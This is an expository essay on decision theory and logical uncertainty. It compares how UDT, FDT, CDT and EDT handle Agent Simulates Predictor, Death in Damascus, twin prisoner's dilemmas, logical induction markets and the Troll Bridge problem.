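In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem of Gary Drescher's, an agent seems to lose money by being able to calculate too much. The predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail. She relies on a general understanding of its decision theory and its computing power. The agent follows UDT and can simulate her completely:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what she predicted.
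2. The prediction is now certain, whatever the agent supposes about its own choice, so it calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
3. The predictor works out in advance that the agent will reason this way, and leaves the second box empty.

A UDT agent that can calculate the prediction takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that can't calculate it can treat the prediction as depending on its choice, take one box and get $1,000,000. CDT recommends two boxes in either case, so the two theories disagree here only when the agent can't calculate the prediction.

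The outcome can depend on the axioms that the agent and predictor use as well as on their computing power, as a formal version by Slepnev shows. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on, and takes the first act for which it finds such a proof. Suppose the predictor can search through more proofs, but the agent has stronger axioms, which imply that whatever the predictor proves is true. The agent then takes one box and gets the $1,000,000. If they swap axioms and search limits, the agent takes both boxes and finds the second one empty.

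In the unsuccessful version, the agent can calculate the prediction but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, so perhaps the agent is right to take both boxes. However, it doesn't prove that taking one box would get it a million, and it does prove that taking one box would get it nothing, which looks like another spurious proof.

A logically omniscient agent who knows the predictor's program and its inputs is in the same position as an agent who has finished the simulation. If her version of FDT uses conditional probabilities or proofs, it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. If it uses a small graph with an arrow from her function to the prediction, it still recommends taking one box, because intervening on her function changes the prediction in the graph even though she knows what the prediction is. It is unclear whether the graph should contain that arrow, because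 the predictor reasons about her theory without running her program.

A limited agent could perhaps avoid the trouble by choosing before it runs the simulation, or by ignoring the result, though the usual formal versions of UDT don't do this. A logically omniscient agent has always known the result, so she would have to ignore it. But she can deduce the prediction only if she knows which program the predictor ran. If she doesn't, she is empirically uncertain about the prediction, and her situation is closer to the original Newcomb problem.

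### Random Coin

Soares and Levinstein discuss a problem of Ahmed's that involves two kinds of coin. Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at no cost, and she will die if Death has gone to the same city. He has already predicted where she will be, and his prediction is always right unless she uses a truly random coin. She values her life at $1,000, and a man offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but not how it will land.

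EDT and FDT recommend buying the coin. It gives her an even chance of survival, so it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, whereas choosing a city without it is worth nothing. For CDT, let x be her credence that Death is in Damascus:

U(stay) = (1 − x) × $1,000

U(flee) = x × $1,000

U(buy the coin) = $499

Whatever x is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more, so CDT never recommends buying the coin. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse it.

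A CDT agent then has to choose a city in some other way. Soares and Levinstein assume she tosses a mental coin, which is unpredictable to her but not to Death. They call it "pseudo-random" but don't say why she can't predict it. Her uncertainty is logical if the coin is a calculation she hasn't done, such as finding a distant digit of pi, and empirical if it depends on some detail of her brain that Death has observed and she has not.

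Logical omniscience would let her predict the mental coin only if the coin is a calculation and she knows which one. She would then know which city she was going to, and therefore where Death was. But under CDT she should go to the other city, so she couldn't both follow CDT and be right about where she was going. Her beliefs can be stable only if she remains unsure about something, and because she is logically omniscient, that has to be something empirical.

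None of this affects the dispute about whether she should spend a dollar on the real coin. CDT values one of the cities at $500 or more even if she knows where Death is, and FDT's advice relies on a coin toss that no one could predict using mathematics. An omniscient CDT agent may, however, have more trouble choosing a city.

### Twins who approximate the same theory

Twinky and her clone computed the same decision function. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) argues that real followers of FDT rarely would. An agent with limited computing power can't always work out what the ideal theory recommends, so she uses shortcuts, such as estimating expected utility from random samples. Two agents will probably use different shortcuts and so compute different functions. Supposing that one agent's function returns "silent" then doesn't change what the other's returns. Confessing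 shortens her prison sentence whatever the other does, so FDT and CDT both recommend it.

The post prefers a version of FDT that uses conditional probabilities instead of interventions. To take some invented figures, suppose that Twinky and her clone are each 90% likely to do what the ideal theory recommends, and that their errors are independent. Twinky thinks the ideal theory is as likely to recommend silence as confession. The probability that they make the same choice is then:

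0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With the prison sentences from the earlier example, Twinky can expect 2.62 years if she stays silent and 4.1 years if she confesses, so the conditional version recommends silence.

Suppose she learns that the ideal theory recommends silence, while each of them still has a 10% chance of departing from it. Her clone is 90% likely to be silent whatever she does, because once she knows the recommendation, her own choice is no further evidence about her clone's. She can expect 1.9 years if she is silent and 0.5 if she confesses. If she instead learns that the ideal theory recommends confession, she can expect 9.1 years if she is silent and 4.5 if she confesses. She should confess in either case, so the conditional version recommended silence only because she was unsure of a logical fact.

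But if both prisoners are logically omniscient, neither needs shortcuts. Both can follow the ideal theory exactly, and they compute the same function again:

| | CDT | FDT with interventions | FDT with conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approximate the ideal theory | Confess | Confess | Silent |
| Both approximate it, but Twinky knows what it recommends | Confess | Confess | Confess |
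| Both follow it exactly | Confess | Silent | Depends on whether she knows what program they run |

In the interventions column, which represents FDT as published, removing logical uncertainty creates a dispute with CDT. If FDT disagreed with CDT only because its agents were not logically omniscient, we should expect removing that uncertainty to resolve disputes.

Some supporters of FDT think approximate twins should cooperate too. Soares and Levinstein describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm but, according to the post, don't explain why an approximation is enough. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is 90% likely to make the same choice. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But these are conditional expectations, so they support EDT's way of evaluating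 the choice more directly than FDT's.

A commenter replies that graphs are practical models and that agents can draw them however best helps them predict. A single variable could then represent two similar programs, though this brings back the question of how similar they have to be. Alternatively, both agents might compute the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including the prisoner's dilemma, and use shortcuts only in harder ones. According to the post, they would then have to divide simple problems from hard ones in exactly the same way. This seems too strict, because an FDT agent considers what would happen if her function returned a different output for her present input, so it shouldn't matter if the two functions treat some unrelated problem differently.

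### Why updateless theories use logical uncertainty

Chris Leong asked Dai why UDT needs logical uncertainty, since common cases such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's driver in the desert don't seem to require it. Dai answered that UDT needs it to define what it means for an agent to condition on her own decision. In UDT, the agent conditions on a logical statement of the form "source code X outputs Y" rather than treating "I" as a basic term, which Dai thinks causes many problems. The statement is false for all but one output, so conditioning on it requires a probability distribution that is uncertain about logic.

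Leong still couldn't see why this was necessary in a typical case, and suggested replacing the inconsistent situations with consistent ones. Another participant said standard game theory can handle many of these problems, including Parfit's, if we can take for granted which parts of the world are the agent.

Dai and Leong both seem to have a point. Dai's definition is meant to let an agent find her own decisions in a description of the world that, unlike a game tree, doesn't label them. But if we already know which choices are hers, we can state the usual problems using only empirical uncertainty, as Leong suspected. Dai's answer explains why a particular theory needs logical uncertainty, but leaves open whether the dispute about Newcomb's problem depends on it.

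### Putting a price on unproved statements

Dai's definition requires probabilities for unproved statements, which logical induction can produce. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical induction as a market in shares that are worth $1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A theorem prover steadily adds to a list of proved statements. The prices count as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

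Suppose the market always charged 20 cents for a share in "this digit of pi is a 7", for digits too distant to calculate quickly. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader could sell the shares and gain an average of 10 cents on each. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. Prices likewise have to come to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, often long before there is a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer can calculate such prices.

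An agent can use these prices to get the probability of a payoff conditional on its program returning a certain output. This is an evidential conditional, and Soares says in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* that Dai hopes for something like this instead of FDT's graphs. Demski also regards evidential reasoning as fairly well defined in logical induction, but says there is no accepted account of the logical counterfactuals FDT needs.

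One difficulty is that probabilities don't determine what to hold fixed in a counterfactual. Suppose someone calls heads and the coin lands tails. She would have won by calling tails if we hold fixed how the coin landed, but lost if we hold fixed that her call was wrong. A causal model of the world implies that we should hold the coin fixed. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* points out that logical induction provides no similar way to decide what to hold fixed for mathematical facts.

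Garrabrant describes another difficulty in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), using the choice between $5 and $10. A trader with most of the market's wealth could bet that taking the $10 would be worth nothing, and the agent would then take the $5. The bet was conditional on taking the $10, so it would be void, and the trader could repeat it next time without having lost any money. Nothing forces the market to correct its conditional probabilities for acts the agent doesn't take.

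A logical inductor also has no fixed prior to go back to, so it can't easily be updateless. Garrabrant thinks this matters whenever an agent wants to hide what it knows. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that her refusal would reveal nothing if she had one. A Bayesian agent could use her prior to choose this policy, before taking account of whether she has a secret, but nobody knows how to do the same with a logical inductor's beliefs.

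Even if the conditional probabilities are accurate, they may not support taking one box. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that an EDT agent will learn to take one box only if the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does. Otherwise the agent will learn to take both, as EDT recommends to an agent who knows her own program. In *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory*, swordsintoploughshares (2018) suggests, as an intuition, that being unsure of her own output protects an FDT agent from mistakes like taking the $5. This fits Demski's account. Under a theory that uses conditional probabilities, one-boxing can be attractive because the agent does not know her own output.

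Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent's counterfactual expectations should nevertheless equal her conditional ones, because otherwise she will accept bets that are bound to lose. His main worry about this conclusion is Troll Bridge, a case in which a troll will blow up a bridge if an agent crosses it and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. Almost everyone thinks arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should presumably cross.

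In the Troll Bridge problem, an EDT agent that reasons by proof doesn't cross. If it had a proof that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only if its axioms were inconsistent, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if crossing is provably bad, then it is bad, and by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad. Demski thinks the solution is for counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones in real situations but be able to differ from them in some hypothetical ones, though he has not worked out a theory that does this. An agent who knew every logical truth would not need such a theory here, because she would know that arithmetic is consistent and that the troll will leave the bridge alone. She would therefore cross under CDT, EDT and FDT.
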